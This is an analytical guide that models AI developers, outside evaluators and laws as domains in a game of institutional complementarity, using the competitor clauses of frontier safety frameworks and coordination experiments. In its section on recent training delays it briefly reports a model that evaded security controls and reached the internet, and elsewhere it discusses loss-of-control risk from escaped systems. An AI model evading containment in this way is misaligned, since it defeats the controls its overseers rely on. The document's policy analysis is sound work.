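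This is the best of the three on separation. Thousands of companies buy AI services, most don't train leading models, and few are large enough to change how developers behave. Microsoft and Amazon are exceptions. They have published safety frameworks for their own models but also offer other developers' models to cloud customers, so they belong partly in both domains.

Buyers also differ in size, so the threshold should be a share of spending rather than a share of buyers. Suppose one of a developer's ten customers accounts for 70% of its sales. With the base example's payoffs, that customer alone can push the developer past the two-thirds threshold. The customer can then change the rule it faces, so the parameter assumption fails.

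The evidence for this specification is thin. CIO Dive told corporate technology chiefs that SB 53 would have implications for those who rely on the top AI providers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* says that New York businesses may feel the effects through "vendor diligence and risk management expectations". IRMI, which publishes for the insurance trade, explains the act's disclosure rules. This advice shows that buyers may start asking questions, but the model needs records of customers turning a developer down or insurers raising its premium, which these sources don't provide.

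SB 53 has also made the test harder. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so only disclosure beyond that minimum can now count as a response to buyers.

### When each developer becomes a domain

A common mistake is to put one developer in domain A and its rival in domain B. For example, Anthropic might be in domain A and OpenAI in domain B, with each choosing between holding back and racing. With the stag hunt's payoffs, both of Aoki's conditions hold and there are two equilibria, so the model appears to have worked.

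This model is just the stag hunt with new labels. The two companies sell to many of the same customers, and each domain consists of a single company, so either company can change its domain's rule by itself. The model lacks Aoki's separation of agents. It also leaves out evaluators, so it can't show whether outside testing supports careful release.

The mistake can be harder to spot with larger groups. Treating American developers as one domain and Chinese developers as another would be the same mistake, because the groups compete and choose among the same rules. Such models may describe rivalry well, but evidence that they fit doesn't support a claim of institutional complementarity.

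### Ordering rules from lax to strict

Release practices differ in at least three dimensions: how deeply the developer tests the model, how much it discloses and how long it delays release. One practice is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as strict in every dimension and stricter in at least one. The base example simplifies this by treating strictness as a single quantity, with one strict rule and one lax rule.

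Real frameworks often can't be ranked by strictness. In METR's comparison from December 2025, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, while Magic and Nvidia had the reverse. The modeller can't rank one group above the other without deciding which kind of halt matters more. The laws are no easier to rank. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but doesn't protect whistleblowers, while SB 53 protects whistleblowers but gives developers 15 days to report.

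With two rules in each domain, their order depends partly on how they are labelled. If both of Aoki's conditions fail, swapping the names B1 and B2 reverses both inequalities, and both conditions then hold. The combinations that can last might then be careful developers with light outside testing and careless developers with thorough outside testing. This could happen if outside evaluators concentrate on developers that do little testing of their own. Complementarity in Aoki's sense therefore doesn't imply that strict rules in one domain go with strict rules in the other, so that claim needs its own evidence.

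Renaming may not help once there is a third rule. Suppose developers can also release on schedule and publish the evaluator's full report when it is ready (A3). This involves more disclosure than A1 but less delay. The A3 figures below are invented, like those in the base example.

| Developer's rule | Developer's payoff, thorough testing | Developer's payoff, light testing | Rise in developer's payoff if testing is thorough | Evaluator's gain from thorough testing |
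|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, on schedule | 5 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| A3, on schedule, full report later | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| A1, after testing | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Increasing differences requires the numbers in both of the last two columns to rise or stay the same as the developer's rule gets stricter. The developer's column is highest at A1, but the evaluator's is highest at A3, because thorough work is worth more to an evaluator when the public can read all of it. As a result, no single ordering of the rules meets the condition in both columns.

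The strict and lax pairs are still equilibria in this example, since A1 remains the best reply to thorough testing and A2 to light testing. But the modeller can't infer this from increasing differences and has to check every cell. A3 becomes the developer's best choice when between half and three quarters of evaluators test thoroughly. In the two-rule model, developers would choose A1 or A2 in that range.

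It is safest to model one dimension at a time, such as the number of days a developer waits for outside findings. A modeller who combines several dimensions into a score should state each one's weight and check whether the result holds under different weights.

### Signs that a specification is wrong

Any of these signs is a reason to redraw the domains or rules before estimating payoffs:

- The same body chooses both rules, as when a developer decides how long an evaluator may test and the modeller counts the result as the evaluator's choice.
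- Agents in one domain can't observe the other domain's rule. They can't respond to a practice they can't see, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), an Australian government summary of international research, notes that outsiders struggle to verify developers' commitments.
- One of the four combinations is impossible because of how the modeller defined the rules.
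- A single agent is large enough to change its domain's rule alone.
- Agents in different domains sell to the same customers.
- Agents in one domain want different things, like a hired auditor and a national security agency.
- A law already requires one of the rules, and the law appears nowhere in the model.
- The ranking of two rules changes when the modeller gives more weight to disclosure or delay.
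- The modeller can't name an observation that would show the two practices don't support each other.

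## Check whether one party's caution makes another's pay

After choosing domains and rules, the modeller checks whether a developer would gain more from a stricter practice if the other party were stricter. As in Aoki's conditions, the modeller takes the developer's gain from the stricter practice when the other party is strict and subtracts its gain when the other party is lax. A positive result means the two parties' strict practices are complements, a negative result means they are substitutes, and zero means the other party's strictness has no effect on the developer's gain. In the base example, the result is 1 − (−2) = 3.

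The other party may be in another domain, such as an evaluator or a legislature, or it may be a rival developer. Aoki's conditions cover only parties in other domains. The modeller should check rivals too, because they may affect a developer's choices just as strongly, and their caution may have a different effect. For example, a trusted report could be more valuable to a developer when evaluators are thorough, but less valuable when every rival has one too.

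### Outside evaluators

Two developers' policies fit the mechanism of the base example, in which thorough testing makes a report worth waiting for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) promises outside stress tests of safeguards where a release warrants them and "if high quality third-party testing is available". On paper, what OpenAI does therefore depends on what evaluators can offer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) says that outside reviewers' judgments should carry significant weight with the public. It therefore rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, and warns against those whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A report from a weak or financially dependent reviewer would be worth less to Anthropic.

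A thorough review can also tell the public something that a light one would miss. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold for automated AI research. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects to build. Anthropic had already said in a filing before the review came out that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the review may not have changed anything. No one knows whether Anthropic gained or lost by being reviewed.

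Substitution is most likely in a developer's in-house tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a fault that will cost its developer 10 if nobody catches it before release. In-house tests cost 3 and catch the fault 60% of the time. Light outside tests catch it 20% of the time and thorough ones 80%, regardless of what the in-house tests find.

- With light outside testing, the evaluator misses the fault 80% of the time. In-house tests save 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8, for a net gain of 1.8.
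- With thorough outside testing, the evaluator misses it only 20% of the time. In-house tests save 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2, for a net loss of 1.8.

The test gives −1.8 − 1.8 = −3.6, so the practices are substitutes, and a developer facing thorough evaluators would drop its own tests. The same developer might also wait for the evaluators' findings, as in the base example, so the modeller has to say which practice the claim of complementarity is about.

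There is some evidence that outside review substitutes for public disclosure. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. A report that readers can judge doesn't trigger the requirement, so the reviewer does the checking that the public can't. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions. Without METR, Anthropic might have published more, or it might have withheld the same evidence with nobody checking it.

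Anthropic made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. Rivalry between developers therefore limits what the public learns from even a thorough evaluator, and probably also how much the developer benefits from the evaluator's report. A model in which the developer's payoff depends only on the evaluators' rule can't represent this.

### Laws

Laws and frameworks can support each other. California's and New York's statutes both cite the frameworks that developers had already adopted, and a developer that has one needs less new work to comply. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, applies parts of its existing Preparedness Framework to California's law and the European code of practice. The older document became more useful to OpenAI once there were laws to comply with. This is evidence that a law makes having a framework more valuable,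 but it doesn't show that a law makes a strict framework more attractive than a vague one.

A strict law could also let a developer do less. If customers trust the legal minimum, a developer has less to gain from exceeding it. OpenAI says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, but it might have done even more without those laws. Anthropic handles legal duties that differ from its own policy in separate documents, so the law can change while the voluntary policy stays the same. In that case, the test would give zero.

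The clearest case of substitution is model theft. Anthropic recommends that, at its highest thresholds, the whole industry protect models to roughly SL4, a demanding security level defined by the think tank RAND. But the protection needed depends on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, since developers inside it would not have to treat one another as threats. A regime would therefore reduce the security each developer needs if it covered the strongest attackers, but only slightly if it left out a capable state.

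### Whether a rival's caution makes safeguards more valuable

The usual argument for complementarity among rivals is about total risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some of its safeguards would effectively reduce society's risk "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), shows that whether this holds depends on the kind of harm.

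Google DeepMind's argument works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist can use either of two developers' models, and both are equally able to help build a biological weapon. Adding safeguards to one model stops nothing if the other has none, but removes the remaining danger if the other is already safe. This assumes that terrorists know which model is unprotected, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, safeguards on the more famous model will stop a terrorist who knows only that one, even if an obscure rival has none.

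For accidents, the test gives roughly zero, because better safeguards protect a developer's own users whatever its rivals do. If a model gives dangerous health advice, for example, the harm grows with the number of people who use that model.

For loss of control, a rival's caution may even reduce the benefit of one's own. Williams and colleagues imagine a risky model with a 1% chance of causing loss of control. If a rival's model is safe, making the risky one safe lowers the total risk from 1% to 0. If the rival's model is equally risky and the two risks are independent, it lowers the total from 1.99% to 1%, which is almost the same reduction. But they also warn that escaped systems could make one another more dangerous. If two risky models together carried a 3% risk, making one safe would remove 2 percentage points when the rival's was risky and only 1 when it was safe. Safeguards would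 then be substitutes, so a rival's carelessness would give a developer more reason to be cautious.

A developer's payoff also differs from total risk. A company may care about total risk, but it also cares about sales, staff and legal liability. Williams and colleagues note that safeguards take time and money, although none of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for weakening them. They also describe a "trust premium", by which a company known for safety attracts customers, partners and staff. That reputation probably helps most when rivals lack it, which makes one company's caution a substitute for another's when they compete for customers.

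In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), claims that competition for staff spreads caution. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. He names no company or practice, and he has an interest in the claim being believed. Even if it is true, it may not show complementarity, because the rivals may only have learned that recruits value the practice. In that case, the practice would have been worth adopting whether or not Anthropic had it. Complementarity requires that Anthropic's adoption make the practice more valuable to its rivals, perhaps by leading recruits to expect it everywhere.

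The same contest can make rivals less careful in another way. Amodei concedes that a race to the top works better for a developer in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that this is a poor exchange if the practices are inadequate. A model that includes only the safety practices rivals copy will omit this increase in speed.

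### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

A competitor clause makes a commitment in a safety framework depend on what rival developers do. The most detailed ones are in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, which sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
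| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

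"Competitors have strong safety measures" and "General upleveling" both make Anthropic more cautious when rivals are more cautious, which is the pattern of complements. The first commits Anthropic to matching competitors' overall safety and can stop development, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. The threshold share is therefore 100%, and one careless competitor with a highly capable model cancels the commitment. Under "General upleveling", a single competitor's better safeguard triggers the commitment, but Anthropic promises only effort.

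The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. The commitment ends if a rival catches up, even a very careful one, and continues while rivals stay far behind, even if they are reckless. A rival's caution matters only indirectly, when it slows the rival down and so extends Anthropic's lead. Modelling this scenario as a response to rivals' safety practices would confuse caution with capability.

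The commitments also leave a gap. If Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models and one rival is careless, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. The policy then doesn't require Anthropic to pause, though in the appendix Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so in cases the scenarios don't cover. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

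It is unclear whether either commitment to delay is already in force. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. Such a doubling occurs across a series of models, while the scenarios refer to a particular model. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, then told investors a day later that the company had. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

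### Why Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitments

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the current policy, it attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

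Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plans include keeping its existing protections against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the more ambitious recommendations.

According to this argument, a developer that pauses alone makes things worse, so the gain from caution is negative when rivals are careless. That is half of what a model with two stable outcomes needs. The promise to match careful competitors suggests the other half, that the gain is positive when rivals are careful. Together they match the stag hunt. But both reflect Anthropic's judgment of the world's safety, and they cover only Anthropic's side of the game. If its rivals would race even against a careful Anthropic, mutual restraint would still not be an equilibrium.

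The argument also depends on the developer having close competitors. With a long lead, a developer could pause for a while and still be ahead. "Anthropic in the lead" recognises this, but the general argument leaves open how long a pause could last before it did more harm than good.

### The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's clause, by contrast, describes when the company may become less cautious. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

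Under these clauses, if neither company can see what its rivals are doing, Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals doesn't bind, while OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are. Anthropic's commitment applies only if it has strong evidence that rivals are careful, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has strong evidence that a rival is careless.

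However, rivals can also affect ordinary release decisions under OpenAI's framework. When its internal safety advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't apply its conditions on relaxing safeguards to these decisions.

Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, allows a similar comparison for misuse. The rationale is that releasing another model probably adds little risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. For models that could automate AI research, the framework doesn't list rivals' weak safeguards among the reasons for accepting a release. That fits the analysis above, in which a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse when the risk is loss of control. Google DeepMind may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches or exceeds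 what similar models have, so the benchmark depends on how strict rivals are. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise in these passages to remain stricter than the developer it compares itself with.

In the February 2025 Meta framework that Williams and colleagues quote, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival have models that could help a terrorist equally well. If the rival's model has no safeguards, the catastrophe could happen without Meta's model, so Meta's model falls below the threshold. If the rival's safeguards work, Meta's model may cross it. The rival's caution can therefore determine whether Meta treats its own model as critical, though Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

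### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make these comparisons reliably. It would have to find out what a rival's model can do, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker and whether relaxing its own would add to total risk. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and they keep some safeguards secret. A company that can't see a rival's safeguards may conclude that there are none. Each of two developers could underestimate the other's safeguards and relax its own, believing that it was still the stricter one.

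Accurate comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one careless developer gives all the others a reason to relax, and a slower "boiling frog" effect, in which each company adds a little risk and nobody notices the total. Suppose each developer accepts an increase in total risk of up to 5% over the level the previous developer left. If six developers each add the full 5%, total risk rises by a factor of 1.05⁶, or about 34%. After a second round it is about 80% above where it began. If the developers had measured from the original level, the second change would already have exceeded the limit.

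OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the other developer gives some protection, because it stops OpenAI from falling to the level of the least careful company. But its ban on meaningful increases in overall risk doesn't set a fixed baseline for measuring them, so risk could still build up slowly while OpenAI stays stricter than the other developer.

However, Williams and colleagues warn that a company which introduces a safeguard and later removes it because of a rival may find it harder to claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare this with asbestos mines that each failed to protect the same worker. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though taking away any one mine would not have prevented the illness. If developers expect courts to reason like this, a careless rival gives them less reason to relax than their frameworks suggest.

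### What the clauses are evidence of

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses allow each company to take rivals' weak safeguards into account, and Anthropic's states what it intends to do under certain conditions. None of them describes a response that has already happened. Williams and colleagues identify six companies whose frameworks refer to competitors in this way, but report no case of one weakening a safeguard as a result. Anthropic says the situation in which one developer pauses while others press on "has not yet arisen".

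The six companies are not independent sources of evidence either. Google DeepMind's framework cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's as part of the discussion that informed it, and Anthropic has said it hoped others would draw on its framework. Some clauses may be alike because one company's drafters read another company's framework.

Recent delays by OpenAI and Anthropic are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, and that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Complementarity would predict that one delay follows another,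 but similar dangers may also explain both. OpenAI acted after one of its models evaded security controls and reached the internet, and Amodei described Anthropic's decision as a proactive response to safety and security concerns.

The best reply is that companies draft such clauses because they expect to need them. A clause that allows weaker safeguards invites criticism and may look bad in court, so a company that thought its rivals' behaviour was irrelevant would have little reason to write one. Anthropic almost says this when it calls the situation "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

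This reply offers reasonable evidence that these companies expect caution to be worth less to them when rivals are careless, which indicates the sign of the difference. It is weaker evidence of the size of the difference. A company might reserve a permission that it thinks it has only a 5% chance of using, if the permission would be valuable and the criticism mild. And a statement that a company "could adjust" doesn't establish that its gain from caution would turn negative.

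Better evidence may come from the procedures attached to the clauses. If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. OpenAI must announce any relaxation under its clause. A modeller could then compare the developer's safeguards before and after the rival's change, and check whether the developer's capabilities or the law changed at the same time.

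## Find the equilibria and the push that moves developers between them

If each domain has two rules, a modeller can find the equilibria by checking four cells. But nine developers choosing separately among three rules can produce 19,683 combinations, not counting the evaluators' choices. A much shorter procedure works if every agent's payoff has increasing differences. The modeller can use the same reasoning to work out how large a penalty or subsidy is needed to move everyone from one equilibrium to another.

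### What the theorems guarantee

Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979 and proved that an agent's best reply in these games never falls when others choose higher actions. He also proved that the games have at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and that one such equilibrium is the greatest and one is the least. At the greatest equilibrium, every agent's action is at least as high as at any other equilibrium. Xavier Vives later showed that agents who start high enough or low enough and keep making best replies move steadily towards an equilibrium.

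Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, added that the greatest and least equilibria bound everything that rational agents might do. If a modeller deletes every dominated action, then every action that has become dominated as a result, and so on, whatever remains lies between the two. Their theorems have four conditions:

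- Each agent's actions form a complete lattice. For any group of actions, there must be a lowest action at or above all of them and a highest action at or below all of them. Any finite list of rules ranked from lax to strict qualifies.
- Payoffs have an upper limit and don't jump in ways that would leave an agent without a best action. This always holds when the number of actions is finite.
- If an action has several dimensions, doing more in one never reduces the gain from doing more in another.
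- Payoffs have increasing differences in the agent's own action and the actions of others.

With two rules in each domain, only the last condition needs checking. The third condition matters if a developer chooses both how much to test in-house and how long to wait for outside findings, because outside findings may make in-house tests less useful.

*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple proof that finite supermodular games have a least and a greatest equilibrium. Every agent starts at its lowest action, and in each round every agent switches to its best reply to the others' current actions. The first round can't lower anyone's action, because everyone starts at the lowest. Best replies never fall when others' actions rise, so no later round can lower an action either. Actions can't rise forever,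 so the process eventually stops, at the least equilibrium. Starting from the highest actions leads to the greatest equilibrium in the same way. Until the process stops, each round moves at least one agent by at least one rule. Twelve agents choosing among three rules each therefore reach an equilibrium within 24 rounds, although they have 531,441 possible combinations.

Milgrom and Roberts point out that their analysis uses only inequalities among payoffs, which helps a modeller whose numbers are invented. If the modeller knows that developers do better by waiting when testing is thorough and by releasing on schedule when testing is light, they can find the equilibria without knowing the size of either advantage.

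The theorems don't apply if one developer's caution makes its rivals' caution less worthwhile, as might happen when caution earns a reputation for safety. With two players, relabelling can fix this, as swapping the names B1 and B2 did earlier. But Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodular Games*, notes that relabelling fails with three or more firms in the standard model where firms choose how much to produce. A modeller who includes nine rival developers therefore can't count on relabelling to make the theorems apply.

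### Best replies in the base example

In the base example, the procedure stops immediately whether it starts from the strict pair or the lax pair, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch. The strict pair is therefore the greatest equilibrium and the lax pair is the least.

Under the earlier fine of 3, the process from the bottom takes two rounds. Developers start waiting, and then evaluators switch to thorough testing. The processes from the bottom and the top both end at the strict pair, which confirms that there is only one equilibrium.

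Without the fine, the two processes stop at opposite corners, so the bounds exclude nothing. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their result is of little help in such cases. Best replies may also never settle down. If developers start by waiting while evaluators test lightly, and both sides respond at once, developers stop waiting just as evaluators become thorough, then both reverse, and so on indefinitely. If the sides respond in turn, they end up at the lax pair when developers go first and at the strict pair when evaluators do.

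A third equilibrium exists if two thirds of each side follow the strict rule, because everyone is then indifferent between following it and not. It is unlikely to last. If slightly more than two thirds of each side follow the strict rule, it becomes the better choice and both shares rise, and if slightly fewer do, both shares fall. *Strategic complementarity in games* cites a proof that mixed equilibria of this sort are unstable under many kinds of learning.

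Two more results from Milgrom and Roberts apply here. First, if a change raises the gain from stricter actions, neither the greatest nor the least equilibrium can become laxer. Second, if an agent taking its laxest action benefits when others are stricter, it does at least as well in a stricter equilibrium as in a laxer one. Developers that release on schedule get 5 under thorough testing and 3 under light testing, and evaluators that test lightly get 4 if developers wait and 2 if they don't. Both groups therefore meet the second condition, and the strict pair is better for both. When light testing adds 4 to developers' payoffs, as in the earlier variant, developers no longer meet the condition and the second result doesn't rank the two pairs.

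### Which equilibrium to expect

One answer is that players will choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them, which here is the strict pair. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave this principle, called payoff dominance, priority in their 1988 theory of how players choose among equilibria. They also developed risk dominance, which compares how much a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT, when two players have different payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of their losses is larger.

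| | Developer's loss from leaving alone | Evaluator's loss from leaving alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pair | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Lax pair | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 |

The lax pair is risk-dominant. A developer with no idea what evaluators will do loses less by wrongly releasing on schedule than by wrongly waiting, and an evaluator likewise loses less by wrongly choosing the lax option. The two threshold shares give the same result, since they add up to 4/3 and the lax pair is risk-dominant whenever their sum is more than 1.

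Risk dominance, unlike the existence of the two equilibria, depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose a penalty lowers a developer's payoff from releasing on schedule by *c*. The product for the strict pair becomes (1 + *c*) × 1, and the product for the lax pair becomes (2 − *c*) × 2. The two are equal at *c* = 1. A penalty between 1 and 2 therefore makes the strict pair risk-dominant, even though the lax pair is still an equilibrium.

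#### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme justified risk dominance by deriving it from uncertainty about payoffs. According to an MIT lecture on their 1993 result, when each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, only the risk-dominant choice remains. Economists call these models global games.

Suppose one developer and one evaluator each have a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *c*. If the developer's estimate is well above 2, it waits whatever the evaluator does. An evaluator with an equally high estimate can work this out, so it tests thoroughly. A developer whose estimate is just below 2 therefore thinks the evaluator is fairly likely to be thorough, so it waits too. The same reasoning extends to lower estimates. A similar chain of reasoning starts below −1, where the developer always releases on schedule, and extends to higher estimates. The two chains meet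 at *c* = 1. In the base example *c* is 0, which is below 1, so the prediction is the lax pair.

History plays no part in this model. If *c* rose above 1 for a year and then returned to 0, developers would become strict and then lax again. But the argument assumes that agents have only their private estimates. Developers and evaluators can also read one another's published reports, and a shared record of what everybody did last year gives them a reason to expect the same this year. Global games are probably a better guide to a new practice than to one with a public record.

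#### Stochastic stability

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models how a group moves between equilibria over a very long time. Agents learn from a sample of past choices, usually pick the best reply and occasionally make a mistake. Now and then, enough mistakes coincide to move everyone to another equilibrium. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends almost all its time at the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, which Young called stochastically stable. In the two-player, two-action case, this is essentially the risk-dominant equilibrium.

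Suppose each of nine developers independently makes a mistake in 5% of rounds. Evaluators respond to what the developers just did, and developers then respond to the evaluators. The strict pair ends if four developers mistakenly rush, because only five of the nine then wait, which is less than two thirds. Four or more mistakes coincide about once in 1,600 rounds. Ending the lax pair takes seven developers who mistakenly wait, and seven or more mistakes coincide only about once in 39 million rounds. In the long run, the lax pair therefore prevails almost all the time.

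But with four rounds a year, even the easier switch would take about 400 years on average. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites this problem, though it adds that switches can come sooner if agents can move through a series of similar states. It also cites a proof that any stable state can be selected in the long run if the modeller chooses suitable error rates. For example, the strict pair could be selected if developers err towards caution much more often than towards haste. Stochastic stability is therefore weak evidence about what developers will do in the next ten years, though the count of four against seven is a useful measure of how fragile each pair is.

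### What people did in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and everyone earns the most when they all choose 7.

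In groups of 14 to 16, efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of people had reached the lowest effort, according to Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). When pairs stayed together, 90% of people reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later studies, and its percentages are for the fifth round.

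| People in the group | Number of groups | Groups whose lowest effort was 7 | Groups whose lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Payoff dominance predicts behavior poorly in this game once a group has more than a few members. Nine developers playing it would struggle to sustain high effort, but that result depends on the rule that the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff. In related experiments that Crawford describes, each member of a nine-person group earned more the closer their effort was to the group's median, and more when that median was high. Almost every group settled on the median of its first round and stayed there, whether it was high or low.

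The base example is closer to the median game, because a single hasty developer barely changes what evaluators gain from thorough testing. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is closer to the minimum game, because one careless competitor with a highly capable model cancels it. If the comparison holds, a history of outside testing should help that practice last more than a history of restraint helps a pledge that depends on every rival. The comparison is loose, since the participants in the experiments were mostly students playing for small sums in a single group, while the model has two domains.

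#### What restores coordination

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) tested whether better incentives could help groups that had already failed to coordinate. In each group, four "employees" each chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40, and earned a bonus that depended on the lowest choice. The bonus was small for the first ten rounds, and by the end of them the lowest choice was zero in 45 of 58 groups. The experimenters then raised the bonus for most groups. Of 38 groups that had been at zero, 15 had everyone at 40 hours ten rounds later, while 11 still had a lowest choice of zero. A control group that stopped and restarted with the same bonus did not improve.

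Larger increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones, and waiting another ten rounds before raising it slightly weakened the effect. Even the largest increase didn't make effort worthwhile for someone who expected a colleague to do nothing. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal for everyone to change together. The model of best replies leaves this out, so it may underestimate what a modest but well-publicised penalty could do.

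Growing a group slowly can also help. Weber began with pairs and added people, usually one at a time, until the group had twelve. When newcomers could see the group's past results, five of nine groups kept their lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of them held it at 7. In all three groups whose newcomers couldn't see past results, the lowest effort fell to 1, as it did in all five groups that started with twelve. A strict norm might therefore spread better from two or three developers with a visible record than from a simultaneous launch by all nine.

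Another remedy is to let people choose whom they deal with. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011) reports that groups with this freedom reached the best equilibrium whatever their size, because careful members excluded careless ones until the careless ones improved. Developers can't exclude a rival from the market, but evaluators and customers might refuse to deal with it. Communication also helps. BSE's *It’s What You Say, Not What you Pay* describes research in which communication between managers and employees helped more than financial incentives.

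### A temporary penalty with a lasting effect

Suppose developers and evaluators are at the lax pair, and a government imposes a penalty of 2.5 on developers that release without waiting for outside testing.

| Stage | Payoff from waiting (A1) | Payoff from releasing on schedule (A2) | What developers do | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 1 | 3 | Release on schedule | Test lightly |
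| Penalty begins | 1 | 0.5 | Wait | Test lightly |
| Evaluators respond | 6 | 2.5 | Wait | Test thoroughly |
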